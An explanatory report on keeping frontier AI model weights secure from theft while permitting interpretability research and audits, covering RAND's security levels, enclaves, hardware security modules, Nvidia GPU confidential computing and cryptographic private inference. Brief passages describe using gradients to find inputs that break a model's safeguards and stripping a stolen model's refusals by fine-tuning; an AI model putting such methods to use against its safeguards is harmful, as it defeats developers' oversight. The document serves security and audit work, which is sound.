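# Keeping frontier AI weights from every person while still allowing interpretability research and audits

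## Model weights and what an auditor wants to see

Model weights are the numbers that an AI system learns during training. In a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, they hold most of what training produced, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable of their day, therefore have strong reasons to keep the weights secure. They also face calls to let other people inspect their models. Interpretability researchers want to trace how a model's internal computation produces its behaviour, outside auditors want to check a company's safety claims, and investigators want to find out what happened after an incident. The deeper kinds of inspection work directly on the weights, which security teams would like to keep from everyone.

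### One layer of a model

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers, and most of the computation in each layer is multiplication and addition. For example, a layer with two inputs and two outputs might have four weights: 3 and 1 for the first output, and −1 and 4 for the second. If the input is (1, 2), the first output is 3×1 + 1×2 = 5, and the second is −1×1 + 4×2 = 7.

The weights (3, 1, −1 and 4) stay the same whatever the input. The results, 5 and 7, are activations, which depend on the input. A gradient measures how much a small change in a weight would change an output. Raising the weight 1 to 1.1 raises the first output from 5 to 5.2, because that weight multiplies an input of 2, so the gradient of the output with respect to that weight is 2. Training makes an enormous number of such small adjustments.

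Gradients with respect to the input are also useful to an auditor, but in the toy layer they reveal the weights. Raising the first input by 0.1 raises the first output by 0.3, so the gradient is 3, which is the weight itself. Real models have many layers with non-linear steps between them, so the relation is much less direct, but the concern still applies. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, warn that some derived quantities, such as weights multiplied by the activations that feed into them, may let someone reconstruct the parameters. They add that sharing a small subset of the actual weights probably poses little risk. A rule that bans only the sharing of weights would therefore allow auditors to receive those derived quantities, while needlessly forbidding them a small subset of the weights.

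The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the model developer Anthropic.

### Why nobody can recall a stolen copy

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, explains why a thief would want the weights in particular. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes). Those figures are old, but they show how much a thief saves by paying only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), but that is a far smaller secret, and the structure of the weights may reveal it.

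In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, explains that a company's other defences work only on its own servers. A thief who runs the model elsewhere avoids the company's monitoring of requests and can remove the model's trained refusals with a little further training, known as fine-tuning. A company can cancel a customer's account or change a leaked password, but it has no such control over a file on someone else's disk and cannot find out how many other copies exist. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which a leading model had "irreversibly leaked", and its notes cite press accounts of leaks from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

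### From black box to white box

Auditors describe their access to a model in levels borrowed from software testing. The lowest is black-box access, in which the auditor chooses inputs and reads outputs. This is enough to ask a model a fixed set of dangerous questions and score the answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on evidence in AI auditing, treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit. Black-box tests can be reused when the developer changes the model's architecture, and they examine the system that people will actually use. The usual objection is that auditors can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

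Grey-box access adds some internals, such as the model's probabilities for each possible next token, or its activations. The probabilities let an evaluator estimate how often the model would give a harmful answer without drawing thousands of samples. For activations, Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model flatters its users' politics. The auditor could train a small classifier, called a probe, to detect from the activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no probe could do this, that would be better evidence against this kind of flattery than any number of neutral-looking answers.

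White-box access gives an auditor full access to the model, including its weights. The auditor can then use gradients to search for inputs that make the safeguards fail, whereas a black-box tester has to guess which wordings might work.

Writers on auditing disagree about the boundaries between levels of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts viewing activations and fine-tuning on the auditor's own data as grey-box, and reserves white-box for changing activations, reading gradients and redefining the training objective. Casper and colleagues put fine-tuning and most work on activations above grey-box. Charnock and colleagues count access to the model's written reasoning as black-box, while *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts it as grey-box. A company that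 reports a "grey-box audit" therefore discloses rather little unless it also lists what the auditor could do.

Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor can run any computation on the model remotely but cannot copy its parameters. In their table of the audit techniques each kind of access permits, the only difference between de facto and full white-box access is that full access allows copying the parameters. If they are right, an auditor who never holds the weights loses no method of inspection. They also concede that nobody yet knew how to build an interface that was comprehensive, flexible and secure all at the same time.

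Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators often get only black-box access, and that two evaluators had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. They propose three levels, each pairing a degree of model access with a matching amount of information about the model. They suggest the white-box level for models whose capabilities jump sharply, or for cases where privacy-preserving tools can support it.

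### Documents, logs and staff

Much of what auditors ask for lies outside the model itself, such as source code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. Casper and colleagues call this outside-the-box access. For example, an auditor who learns that the people rating a model's answers during training were an unrepresentative group knows which biases to look for. That fact would be harder to learn through white-box access.

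Brundage and colleagues extend the list to much more of the company's internal information, including system logs, incident reports, board minutes, approval emails, interviews with the staff who run a process, and records of how the company used its computing power. An auditor might compare those computing records with the training runs the company has declared to look for undeclared models. None of this requires access to the weights. Brundage and colleagues also list "privacy-preserving access to model weights for interpretability and verification", separately from access to activations and gradients.

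### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the key can read it. Encryption at rest protects a file on a disk, and encryption in transit protects it as it moves between machines. Both are routine, but neither protects the weights while the model is running, because an ordinary chip has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. An intruder who has reached the machine can wait until the weights are decrypted and then copy them. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that the vast majority of systems were vulnerable to this attack.

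Encryption in use is meant to close the gap. Its purest form, homomorphic encryption, does arithmetic on the encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it could not yet handle the scale and speed that large models need. The practical alternative, confidential computing, decrypts the weights only inside an enclave, a region of hardware whose memory the machine's own operator cannot read. Only software that someone has approved beforehand can get the key. The term "encrypted in use" is therefore slightly inaccurate, because the weights are unencrypted inside the enclave and their secrecy depends on how well the hardware keeps people out.

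### The RAND study and what followed

Most of the current debate uses terms from RAND's 2024 study. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. These range from exploiting unpatched software and guessing passwords to bribery, extortion, intercepting stray electrical signals and military takeover. The vast majority had already been used against real systems of some kind. The study defined five security levels, each by the kind of attacker it should stop, and set benchmark measures for each.

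| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what the benchmark adds for weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and an access log |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights only on servers, with tracking of every copy |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Software interfaces that make copying hard |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output; confidential computing |
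| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone |

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 out of reach for any company. For the near term, it urged developers to gather all copies of the weights onto a few monitored systems, give fewer people access, harden the interfaces through which staff use the weights, and adopt confidential computing. The experts overwhelmingly supported confidential computing but thought it was not yet ready for production. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

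In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo argued for the cut by supposing that a chief executive is 98 per cent sure of each of 50 employees. The chance that all 50 are honest is then 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36 per cent, so the chance of a leak is about 64 per cent. This result depends heavily on the assumed figure. At 99.9 per cent the chance of a leak drops to about 5 per cent, and nobody can measure trust that precisely. Still, every additional person with access adds some risk, and Nevo said that even the labs most serious about security gave hundreds of people access at the time. He named interpretability researchers among those who needed it.

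Nevo proposed changing the kind of access staff have instead of simply withdrawing it. Staff could run code that security experts had vetted in advance, or run their own code on a server that restricts how much output comes back. For the rare work that requires unrestricted access to the weights, they could work in a secured room and leave without the data. Nevo mentioned some interpretability research as a possible example, but noted that people dispute whether it needs such access.

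In the May talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) described the SL5 Task Force, a cross-industry group of about 40 people that aims to make SL5 available to American labs within three years. Thiergart, who co-leads the group, estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with some well below. She also said that researchers still sometimes had weights on their laptops, which would fail the SL2 benchmark. This was one informed person's guess, and companies do not publish their levels. In June, Pattern Labs and Anthropic published their design principles for running models inside enclaves. By then, the three biggest cloud providers all had confidential-computing products.

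*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, applies the same method to the know-how behind a model and identifies 44 attack vectors and another five security levels. Know-how is harder to contain than weights, which a company can keep in one place, because it is spread across code, messages and people's heads, and a short conversation can give some of it away. Interviews and design documents usually call for less caution in an audit than access to the weights, but protecting know-how requires more caution with them. They cannot leak the weights, but they can leak the methods that produced them, and an enclave does not prevent that. RAND writes that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels, and public knowledge of the companies' actual defences is not much firmer than that.

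### Three different goals

Someone who wants a company to secure its weights may have any of three goals. The security levels do not clearly distinguish these goals, because they rank attackers and are less specific about which people are allowed to read the file.

The least strict goal is to keep the weights from outsiders. A company can meet it while letting its own researchers open the files whenever they like, so internal interpretability work is unaffected. The SL2 benchmark, which does not consider insiders, sets roughly this goal. External auditors are outsiders, however, and would have to work on the premises or through a controlled interface. Casper and colleagues compare on-site audits to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear facilities in person.

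A stricter goal is to prevent any single employee from stealing the weights. People can still work with them, but only through restricted interfaces and with a colleague's approval for anything sensitive, so a thief would need an accomplice or a technical break-in. RAND's benchmarks address this at SL3. Even the stricter SL5 allows supervised access, though it tries to stop approved people from carrying large amounts of data out of the room.

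The strictest goal is that no person can read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic raise it for models with dangerous capabilities, at SL4 or above. They write that the owner of such a model may want to isolate the weights starting from the first stage of training, so that even the owner has no direct access. Only approved software would have access. This arrangement still depends on people, because somebody has to write and sign that software, and its outputs, such as gradients, may carry information about the weights. The paper mentions interpretability research as a use for confidential computing but leaves it out of scope.

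The goal may be that no outsider has the weights, that no employee can take them, or that nobody can read them at all. Researchers, auditors and investigators can use black-box tests, company records and staff interviews under all three goals. Reading activations, taking gradients, fine-tuning a model and examining the weights directly are harder to reconcile with these goals, and which methods remain possible depends on the goal.

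## How enclaves and hardware security modules are designed to keep weights from people

Pattern Labs and Anthropic use the term "confidential model" for the case where a system decrypts a model's weights only inside an enclave. They mainly have in mind a developer that wants to run its model in a cloud company's data centre, or on a customer's premises, without handing over the weights. The same design can also keep the weights from the developer's own staff, but the protection then depends far more on who controls the keys and who approves the software.

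An imaginary model with one trillion weights will serve as the example here. At two bytes per weight, it fills two terabytes.

### The encrypted file and its key

Training normally leaves the finished weights unencrypted on the developer's own storage. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to deal with this. The developer can harden the training servers, encrypt the weights as soon as they are final, and destroy the plain copy. Alternatively, it can train the model inside an enclave, so that no plain copy exists outside one. Destroying the plain copy helps only if nobody has kept another, for instance in a backup, and their paper does not explain how to train in an enclave.

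The developer encrypts the two terabytes of weights with a data key, a random number typically 32 bytes long. A second key, which stays inside a key-management service, encrypts the data key. In this scheme, called envelope encryption, the service only has to decrypt the short data key and never handles the weights. The developer can then keep the encrypted weights in ordinary cloud storage. A thief who copies them can't use them yet, but may keep the file in case the cipher or the key service later fails.

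Key-management services commonly keep their most important keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that stores keys and uses them without releasing them. An HSM accepts a short list of commands, such as signing a message or decrypting a data key. The US government's standard for these devices, FIPS 140-3, has four levels, and at the higher levels the device must react to tampering, for example by erasing its keys. Accredited laboratories test products against the standard, but certification covers only the device, so an owner can still give the wrong people permission to use it.

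An HSM cannot run a large language model. Its storage is meant for keys and is typically several megabytes. Even at 100 megabytes per device, the imaginary model would fill 20,000 HSMs, and their small processors would have to do the work of a cluster of AI chips.

An HSM can require several people to approve an operation. A company might issue cards to five officers and set the HSM to require any three of them before it exports a key or accepts a new policy. If each person is 98 per cent likely to be trustworthy, as Nevo assumes, the chance of a leak is 64 per cent when 50 employees can each act alone. With the five officers, at least three would have to be dishonest, which has a chance of about 1 in 13,000. This calculation assumes that officers turn dishonest independently of one another, and it leaves out honest officers who approve something they have not understood, which is probably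 the more common failure.

Where the key service runs matters as much as how it stores keys. The cloud provider's service is the most convenient choice, and some of these services can already check enclaves. But the provider could use the key itself, and so could anyone who took over the developer's administrator account and edited the access policy. A developer can avoid relying on the provider by running the key service on its own machine, but its own administrators would still control the key. It would also have to build the service securely, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider a hard engineering task.

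The remaining option is to run the key service inside the enclave, so that the key never exists anywhere else. Pattern Labs and Anthropic think RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 effectively make this necessary. It is awkward to build because some enclaves have no permanent storage, so the key may exist only in the memory of an enclave that has to stay switched on. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline except when an enclave needs to load the weights, and logging every use.

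### How an enclave proves what it is running

For a large model, the enclave is often a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a simulated computer. Several can share one physical server under the control of a program called a hypervisor, which can normally read the memory of all of them. Intel's Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP are processor features that prevent this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, by Gu, Valdez and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University, explains that the processor gives each confidential machine its own temporary key, and a circuit in the processor encrypts data on its way out to the memory chips and decrypts it on its way back. The data is unencrypted inside the processor, where only the processor's access rules protect it.

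An enclave also switches off breakpoints, traces and other tools for looking inside a running program. An interpretability researcher cannot read a model's activations by attaching a debugger from outside, so the code that records them has to be part of the program in the enclave.

As the enclave starts, the system computes a hash of each layer of software, from the boot code up to the program that will run the model. A hash is a short fingerprint, and changing a single character of the software produces a completely different one. The hardware signs the list of hashes with a key whose origin goes back to the chip maker. The signed list is the attestation, and the exchange that follows releases the data key:

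1. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which stays in the enclave, can decrypt it.
2. The enclave sends the key service its attestation, which includes the public key, along with the encrypted data key.
3. The key service checks the signature and compares the hashes with those in its policy. If they differ, the exchange ends.
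4. If they match, the key service decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the enclave's public key, and sends it back.
5. The enclave recovers the data key and uses it to decrypt the weights.

All of these messages pass through the server operator's software. The operator can block them but cannot read the data key, because the private key never leaves the enclave.

A matching hash identifies the program but doesn't show that it is safe. If the approved version sent the weights out over the network, it would still pass this check.

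### From the processor to the GPU

The weights are now in plain form inside a virtual machine on the server's main processor, the CPU. Most of a model's arithmetic takes place on separate chips called GPUs, so the weights have to be moved again, from the CPU to the GPUs. Nvidia introduced the first commercial GPU with confidential computing in its Hopper generation, which includes the H100. The company's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) requires a CPU with Intel TDX or AMD SEV, and recommends the SNP version of SEV because it also protects memory against tampering.

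When the GPU starts up, it and the virtual machine establish a shared secret. On an H100, they derive 44 keys from it for different kinds of traffic. Before sending anything sensitive, the virtual machine checks the GPU. Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each chip at manufacture, and the GPU produces a signed report with 64 records of its firmware (the built-in software that runs the chip) and settings. A program in the virtual machine compares these records with reference values from one Nvidia server and checks with another whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. Nvidia's system lets programs use the GPU only after it passes these checks.

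The virtual machine then encrypts the weights and places them in a "bounce buffer", a region of memory that both the GPU and the server's operator can read. The GPU fetches the encrypted data and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. Each message uses a different counter value, so identical data looks different each time it is encrypted, and an old message will not work if someone resends it. An authentication tag reveals any change made in transit.

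The weights are no longer encrypted once they reach the GPU's memory. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the IBM study, explains that the GPU protects its memory by access control alone. A firewall stops the rest of the server from reading the protected region, which can take up about 90 per cent of the memory. The paper attributes the lack of encryption to Nvidia's assumption that nobody will realistically open the chip package and probe the connections inside. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) confirms that the weights are unencrypted on both Hopper and the newer Blackwell generation, but gives speed as the reason, because the GPU reads the weights from memory at every step of the computation and decrypting them each time would take too long.

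In Nvidia's design, the GPU's protections depend on the CPU's enclave. The virtual machine in that enclave handles the unencrypted weights before the GPU does, holds the keys to the link between them, runs the check on the GPU and has full power to configure it. An intruder who took over the virtual machine would therefore defeat the GPU's protections as well. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which the key service releases the data key directly to the GPU, and the CPU only passes on encrypted data that it cannot read. That would remove the need to trust the CPU, but Nvidia's system requires a CPU enclave.

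### Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the imaginary model would need at least 25 of them, and the connections between them would need protection too. On Hopper, Nvidia supports a protected group of eight GPUs in one machine, but the traffic between them over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection, is unencrypted. Gu and colleagues cite performance as the reason. Blackwell encrypts NVLink traffic, also for up to eight GPUs in one virtual machine. The 25 H100s would occupy four such machines, and the network between the machines would also need protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave connections between AI chips out of their design.

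Nvidia's Rubin generation is meant to remove this limit. Nvidia's product page *Confidential AI Solutions* describes a rack in which 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs form a single security domain. According to VentureBeat, the rack encrypts every connection between them. These descriptions are brief, promotional and far less detailed than the white paper on Hopper and Blackwell.

| Where the weights are | Hopper | Blackwell | Rubin rack |
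|---|---|---|---|
| CPU memory | Encrypted by the Intel or AMD processor | Encrypted by the Intel or AMD processor | In the security domain; method not stated |
| Between CPU and GPU | Encrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted, according to VentureBeat |
| Between GPUs | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Encrypted, according to VentureBeat |
| GPU memory | In plain form, behind access control | In plain form, behind access control | "Protected"; method not stated |

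Vendors can also announce features before their products support them. Nvidia's August 2025 white paper describes a faster method for Blackwell, in which the hardware encrypts the link directly, without a bounce buffer. In early 2026, Gu and colleagues found from the release notes for Nvidia's driver (the software a computer uses to control the GPU) that both Hopper and Blackwell still supported only bounce buffers. Linux added its first support for the faster method in February 2026.

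Rubin also changes who has to be trusted. On Hopper and Blackwell systems, Intel or AMD vouches for the CPU and Nvidia vouches for the GPU. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72 server* reports that the Rubin rack relies on the confidential-computing feature of Nvidia's own Vera CPU. Because Nvidia designs both kinds of processor and the links between them, there are fewer suppliers to check, but no company independent of Nvidia vouches for the CPU.

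Nvidia also launched Confidential Bare Metal, a product aimed at AI labs, on 21 October 2026, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). A lab runs its model on dedicated servers in another company's data centre, and the hardware is meant to keep that company from accessing the weights. The lab operates and verifies the environment. As Nvidia describes it, the product keeps weights from outsiders. Keeping them from the lab's own administrators would take further controls on the keys and the code.

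### What outsiders could inspect

Gu and colleagues tried to reconstruct how Nvidia's system works because the company has published so little about it. Its documents name several security processors inside the GPU without properly explaining what each one does. In a conference talk, Nvidia engineers said that one of these processors performs attestation, but the company's patents describe a different one doing so. The researchers think this makes no difference to security, since both processors lie inside the trusted boundary. Still, the release of the key depends on attestation, and outsiders cannot tell which part of the chip performs it.

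The researchers could read and modify Nvidia's open-source drivers and observe some of the closed software's behavior by replacing a cryptographic library it calls. They could not examine the GPU's firmware or the inner workings of CUDA, the Nvidia software that AI programs use to run on the chip.

In one experiment, researchers tested the firewall by acting as a hostile operator. They tried to read all 16 megabytes of the address space for an H100's control registers, small storage cells that hold its settings and status. In normal mode, about 8 per cent of some 4.2 million reads returned a value. In confidential mode, only 1,042 did, or 0.02 per cent. The firewall evidently works, but no public document explains what those 1,042 addresses are for or why they have to stay readable.

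They also traced six routes by which data moves between the virtual machine and the GPU. On the five they could follow, the system protected most of the content but exposed some surrounding information, such as the state of command queues and signals that a task had finished. The timing of some transfers also hinted at their size. Model weights travel by the sixth route, CUDA, which the researchers marked "unknown" for both secrecy and protection against tampering. They saw CUDA fetch the right encryption keys and inferred that it encrypts the weights with them, but could not confirm it. The "unknown" rating isn't evidence of a leak, but it means that developers who use the system have to trust Nvidia to protect the transfer that matters most to them.

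The experiments used one H100 at a time, so they did not test the encrypted links between Blackwell GPUs. The team reported its findings to Nvidia.

### From holding weights to approving code

If everything works, the developer's staff never open the weights file again, but they still write the program that decrypts it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic require that this program use the weights only as strictly needed to run the model, and RAND wants the code specified in advance, audited and signed. An engineer who could once have copied the file must now get a harmful change past the reviewers. That is much harder and leaves a record, but the secrecy of the weights now depends on the reviewers.

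Reviewers have to check more than the source code, because computers run a compiled version and a compromised build server could add something the reviewers never saw. The strongest remedy that Pattern Labs and Anthropic offer is a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces an identical file. Each party compiles the program separately and compares the result with the published version, so nobody has to trust whoever built it. Where this is impossible, experts can analyse the compiled program directly or rely on a version that a third party has already checked.

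The program also depends on other people's code, including an operating system and large AI libraries such as PyTorch. A flaw in any of it could expose the weights, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend starting from an empty system and adding only what the program needs. The tools that build the program need checking too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security talk which showed that the build tools for one kind of enclave downloaded software over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker on the network could have replaced it.

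This burden is manageable for ordinary use. The enclave program is a generic loader that can serve many models, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect that a well-designed one would seldom need to change. Interpretability research is harder to accommodate because researchers often change their code between experiments, and every change produces a new hash that the key service will reject until someone approves it. Their programs also break the rule about doing only what running the model requires, because their purpose is to extract the model's internal numbers.

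A company could approve each experiment separately, which would be slow, or approve a general research tool once, with a fixed menu of operations. Reviewers of the general tool would have to consider everything a determined user could extract over thousands of requests, including gradients that may carry information about the weights. Attestation can show that the approved tool is running, but not how much its outputs reveal.

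### Who still has to be trusted

Trust starts with the chip makers, because everything else depends on their keys. Intel or AMD must have built the CPU's protections correctly, Nvidia must have done the same for the GPU, and each company must keep its attestation keys secret. An attacker with a stolen signing key could forge an attestation for a machine with no protection. Nvidia also signs the GPU's firmware and supplies the reference values and the list of revoked certificates, so a customer who checks an Nvidia GPU relies on Nvidia for both the report and the data used to check it.

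Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone who can edit the key policy can "technically decrypt" the weights without touching an enclave, because they can add a rule that gives themselves access. Requiring several people to approve each edit is therefore more useful here than almost anywhere else in the system. When these people discover a flaw in an old version of the enclave program, they must also remove its hash from the approved list. Otherwise, an attacker can run the old version and get the key.

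People with physical access to the machines also remain a risk. Nvidia aims to stop basic physical attacks, such as recording the traffic between CPU and GPU, but its white paper puts "sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope. The people with this access include the provider's technicians if the model runs in a rented data centre, and some of the employees the design was supposed to exclude if it runs in the developer's own building.

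A design document cannot show that a company has followed it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic present a reference design and say that their discussion of threats is not a full security review of any finished system. A real installation might run the enclave in debug mode, which lets an operator watch the program and would probably also allow the weights to be decrypted outside the enclave. Newer proposals may be far from a working installation. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that the public demonstration of one such standard, from the company OPAQUE, uses synthetic evidence in place of attestations from real chips.

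Independent inspection can help check security claims that outsiders can hardly verify themselves. Amazon says that its Nitro servers give its own operators no way into customers' machines, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a review of this claim by the security firm NCC Group. Such a review covers only one system at one time. Attestation also can't rule out a second copy of the weights, because it describes only the machine that produced it. An unencrypted file left over from training could be on another server while every check on the enclave succeeds.

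## Computing on weights that no party holds

Cryptographers have found ways to do a model's arithmetic without any machine, even an enclave, holding readable weights. Mathematical proofs back these methods, under assumptions about who takes part. The main obstacle so far is that they are slow.

### Shares of a weight

Secret sharing splits a number into pieces that reveal nothing on their own. For example, a weight of 5 can be split between two parties using arithmetic modulo 11, which keeps only the remainder after dividing by 11. One party gets the share 7 and the other gets 9. The shares add up to 16, which is 5 modulo 11. The party with the 7 learns nothing about the weight from its share, because every value from 0 to 10 is still possible.

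The two parties can multiply this weight by a known input, 3, without putting it back together. The first computes 7×3 = 21 and keeps the remainder modulo 11, which is 10. The second computes 9×3 = 27 and keeps 5. Their results add up to 15, or 4 modulo 11, which matches the true product, 5×3 = 15, modulo 11. Real systems use a far larger modulus, such as 2 to the 64th power, and store fractions as scaled whole numbers.

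Additions are just as easy, since each party adds its own shares. If the weights were the only secret, the parties could do most of a layer separately. But the activations that enter the second layer depend on the weights of the first, and perhaps on an auditor's private question, so they must stay secret too.

### Why the parties have to communicate

Suppose the weight 5 and an activation of 3 are both split into shares. Their product includes the first party's share of the weight times the second party's share of the activation, and neither party can compute that alone. In the usual solution, which Donald Beaver published in 1991, a dealer gives the parties shares of two random numbers in advance, say 2 and 6, and of their product, 12, which is 1 modulo 11. The parties then publish the weight minus 2, which is 3, and the activation minus 6, which is −3, or 8 modulo 11. These differences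 reveal nothing, because neither party knows the random numbers. The product is 1 + 3×6 + 8×2 + 3×8 = 59, which is 4 modulo 11, and each party can work out its own share of that sum. The method requires one exchange of messages, which can cover a whole matrix.

Softmax, which turns a model's attention scores into positive numbers that add up to one, is harder. It raises a constant to the power of each score and divides by the total. Many systems approximate the exponential with short polynomials, each valid over one interval, and must find the right interval without revealing the score. The shares don't indicate a number's size (5 can be split into shares of 7 and 9, both larger than 5). In *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), the parties publish the score plus a random mask, and each party gets special keys for comparing the masked number with the interval boundaries. Each mask can be used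 only once, because two numbers published under the same mask would reveal the difference between them.

On ordinary chips, matrix multiplication takes most of the time. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) explain in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* that when the computation is done cryptographically, the non-linear steps take most of the time instead.

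### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption lets a single party compute on encrypted numbers without having the key. In a toy version, far too weak to use, the secret key is 1001. The key holder encrypts a digit by adding a random multiple of 10 and a random multiple of 1001. The digit 2 might become 2 + 30 + 7,007 = 7,039, and 3 might become 3 + 10 + 4,004 = 4,017. To decrypt a number, the key holder divides it by 1001 and takes the last digit of the remainder. Someone without the key can multiply the two encrypted numbers to get 28,275,663. The key holder divides that by 1001 and gets a remainder of 416, whose last digit is 6, or 2×3.

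The remainders were 32 and 13 before the multiplication and 416 after it. Multiplying by the encrypted 3 again would push the remainder past 1001, and decryption would give the wrong digit. Real schemes also allow only a limited number of multiplications before a slow step called bootstrapping has to refresh the encrypted number. The scheme in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (Kanpak and Unat, 2026) allows 13 multiplications in a row before a bootstrap, which takes about 0.37 seconds on one H100 GPU.

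Their system generates text without help from the user's computer. With GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, it takes 4,630 seconds to process the prompt and then 544 seconds to generate each token. Processing a prompt is much faster per token than generating text. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processed a 128-token prompt with the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 in 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Answering a multiple-choice question takes little more than processing the prompt, so eight H100s could get through 1,000 questions of that length in about seven hours.

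An auditor could use this to keep test questions secret from the developer. The auditor encrypts the questions, the developer runs the model on the encrypted text, and only the auditor, who never sees the weights, can decrypt the answers. But in both systems the server multiplies the encrypted text by unencrypted weights, so the developer still has the weights file. Encrypting the weights as well would make the multiplications take more computation, and whoever held the key could decrypt the weights. Several parties could each keep part of that key, but they would have to be trusted not to combine the parts.

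### Minutes and gigabytes per token

In 2023, PUMA became the first of these systems to run a model with 7 billion weights, according to *From Models to Services* (2026). Three servers held shares of the weights and the prompt, and took about five minutes per token. Das and colleagues collected results from 62 systems published up to July 2026 and projected the resources that four designs would need for larger models. For PUMA, they used the time taken for the second token, which excludes the time spent on the prompt.

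| Design | Published result, 7–13 billion weights | Projection, 70 billion | Projection, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA: three parties, fast local network | 164 s and 2.1 GB per token | 27 min, 21 GB | 2.6 h, 119 GB |
| SIGMA: two parties and a dealer, GPUs | 23–38 s and 12–19 GB, plus 255–419 GB of keys | 115 s, 58 GB, plus 1.4 TB of keys | 384 s, 188 GB, plus 4.9 TB of keys |
| BumbleBee: two parties, partly homomorphic, CPUs | 832 s and 5.6 GB | 2.3 h, 18 GB | 13 h, 43 GB |
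| NEXUS: homomorphic, four A100 GPUs, one query at a time | 28 min | 4 h | 23 h |

The rows can't be used to rank the designs. Das and colleagues found that only one of the 1,891 pairs among the 62 systems had directly comparable published results. SIGMA's timings, for example, exclude time spent on the keys, and sending 1.4 terabytes of keys over a fast local network would take about 20 minutes.

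The largest model in the survey to be run with full cryptographic protection has 13 billion weights, a record set in 2024. One system ran a 70-billion-weight model but encrypted only part of the computation. Public models have passed a trillion weights. An unprotected 70-billion-weight model produces a token in tens of milliseconds, so the private versions are between a thousand and a hundred thousand times slower. If PUMA's running time kept growing in proportion to model size, a trillion-weight model would take about six and a half hours per token, and a 500-token answer would take more than four months.

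Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. This saves less than it could, because the choice of experts depends on the text and must also stay hidden. *SecMoE* (2026) describes a two-party method for such models that sends between 1.8 and 29.8 times less data than two earlier systems, Iron and BumbleBee. This is an improvement, but a small one compared with the gap.

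For comparison, *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites benchmarks in which an enclave caused a slowdown of less than 7 per cent. OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for outside audits, works with both kinds of technology, but its trial with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used an enclave, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025).

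### Parties that do not collude

The proofs behind secret sharing assume that the parties keep their shares apart. In the example above, anyone who obtains both the 7 and the 9 can add them to get the weight. Two organisations could do this with their full files in private and leave no trace.

For a frontier model, the parties might be the developer, a government institute and an independent laboratory. They would have to be separate in practice, not just on paper, because if all three rented servers from the same cloud company or installed the same flawed software, an attacker might get every share in one break-in. They would probably also be in different buildings, which would slow the computation. Das and colleagues calculate that on a 100-megabit connection, sending the data alone would take 24 to 77 minutes per token for a model with 70 billion weights.

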